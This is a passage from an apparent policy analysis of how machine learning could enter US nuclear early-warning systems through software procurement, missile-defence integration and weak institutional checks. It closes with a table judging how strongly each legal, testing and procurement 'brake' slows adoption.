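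Reviewers with clearances can partly make up for this. In its 2022 posture review, the Pentagon said it would commission an independent review, required by Congress, of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning and attack assessment systems. Such a review could examine a machine-learning model properly, but only as it stood at the time, and engineers might retrain it the following month. The House bill's programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon would be better suited to software that changes, provided the operators of warning systems had to take part.

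### Ways around the brakes

Most of these obstacles depend on an official deciding whether to put machine learning into nuclear warning. Modern software purchasing can avoid that decision. SciTec's four remaining FORGE deliveries, due every six months on average, could each contain a new machine-learning model. An official who approves a release for its better cyber defences also approves any new model in it.

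The Senate committee wants to make such releases quicker. Its bill, which aims in part to "accelerate secure software delivery", would speed up software procurement and standardise the Risk Management Framework, the process by which the Pentagon decides whether a system is secure enough to connect to its networks. It would also write testing requirements for AI into law. Faster releases and mandatory testing are compatible in principle, but a test whose data take three years to collect is hard to fit into a six-month release cycle.

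Like the staff contest that helped pay for Northrop's filter, prototype contracts can let work start well before the Pentagon's ordinary budget process would finish. The Space Force used this route for FORGE, and the Defense Innovation Unit may use it for its "synthesis engine".

The Pentagon uses the quick procurement routes less than this suggests. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers they have given it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". These complaints are about the whole Pentagon, but there is no obvious reason why procurement for nuclear warning should be quicker than average.

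Congress may also abolish one of the quicker purchasing offices, the Space Development Agency, which buys the low-orbit tracking satellites. Both chambers' bills would do this, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Senate committee says the change would let the Space Force organise its purchasing better. The agency orders new satellites every two years, and if that practice ended with it, contractors would have fewer chances to offer new software. The Space Force might equally adopt the practice for everything else it buys.

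Machine learning could most easily bypass these constraints through missile defence. If a tracking model built for interceptors also informs nuclear warning crews, no official has to approve machine learning for a nuclear purpose. The 2022 promise would still apply, because it covers every action critical to informing the president, whatever the software was bought for. But someone would have to notice that the model was part of such an action.

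Shanahan considers this kind of indirect integration "all but certain". In September 2025, the month the squadron accepted FORGE, he also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Participants in the federation's workshop, however, believed that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signal processing. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the workshop counted older rule-based software as AI. But it also shows that well-informed people looking for an intention to integrate AI can overlook an ordinary software delivery.

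### Which brakes stop adoption?

The table gives a judgement of each brake's main effect within early warning, if governments apply it roughly as they do now.

| Brake | Main effect | Where it is strongest | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises of human control | Confines machine learning to preparing decisions | Launch authority | Approving a machine's result counts as control |
| Defence laws so far | Confine it in the same way | Carrying out a launch order | They do not restrict warning |
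| Certification and testing | Delay filtering, may stop assessment | Assessing an attack | There is no agreed standard to fail |
| Running old and new systems in parallel | Delays | Filtering and combining sensors | A good trial speeds up approval |
| Cyber and supply-chain security | Delays | Software with many outside suppliers | Buyers have often put the schedule first |
| Preference for proven equipment | Delays, and confines it to modest jobs | Assessing an attack | Small releases attract little attention |
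| Secrecy | Little, and may speed adoption | Foreign and academic review | Cleared reviewers can still look |

Law, diplomacy, testing and procurement are unlikely to stop the adoption of a learned filter. If SciTec's description of FORGE is accurate, they have already failed to keep machine learning out of the software around the filter, and the remaining question is how fast it spreads to other crews. Using machine learning to merge infrared and radar data should take longer, because it would disturb the established rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. Somebody would have to change that rule or argue that the model complied with it, and either would attract attention.

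Assessment is the only stage of early warning where the adoption of machine learning might be delayed until the end of 2032. No law or treaty forbids its use there, so the outcome depends on a few commanders, who would have to approve a model without evidence from a real attack to save a minute or two. They have little reason to do so in peacetime, but a missed attack on an ally, or a new president who wanted faster warning, could quickly change their minds.

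Law, diplomacy, testing and procurement do little to slow the use of machine learning to forecast an attack before launch, even though this use has the weakest technical case. A forecast reaches leaders as an intelligence report and does not pass through the ground software that a warning squadron has to accept. No crew has to run it beside an older system first, and an analyst can start using a commercial model the day it arrives. The promise to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform the president ought to cover such a forecast, but having an analyst forward it already satisfies that promise.
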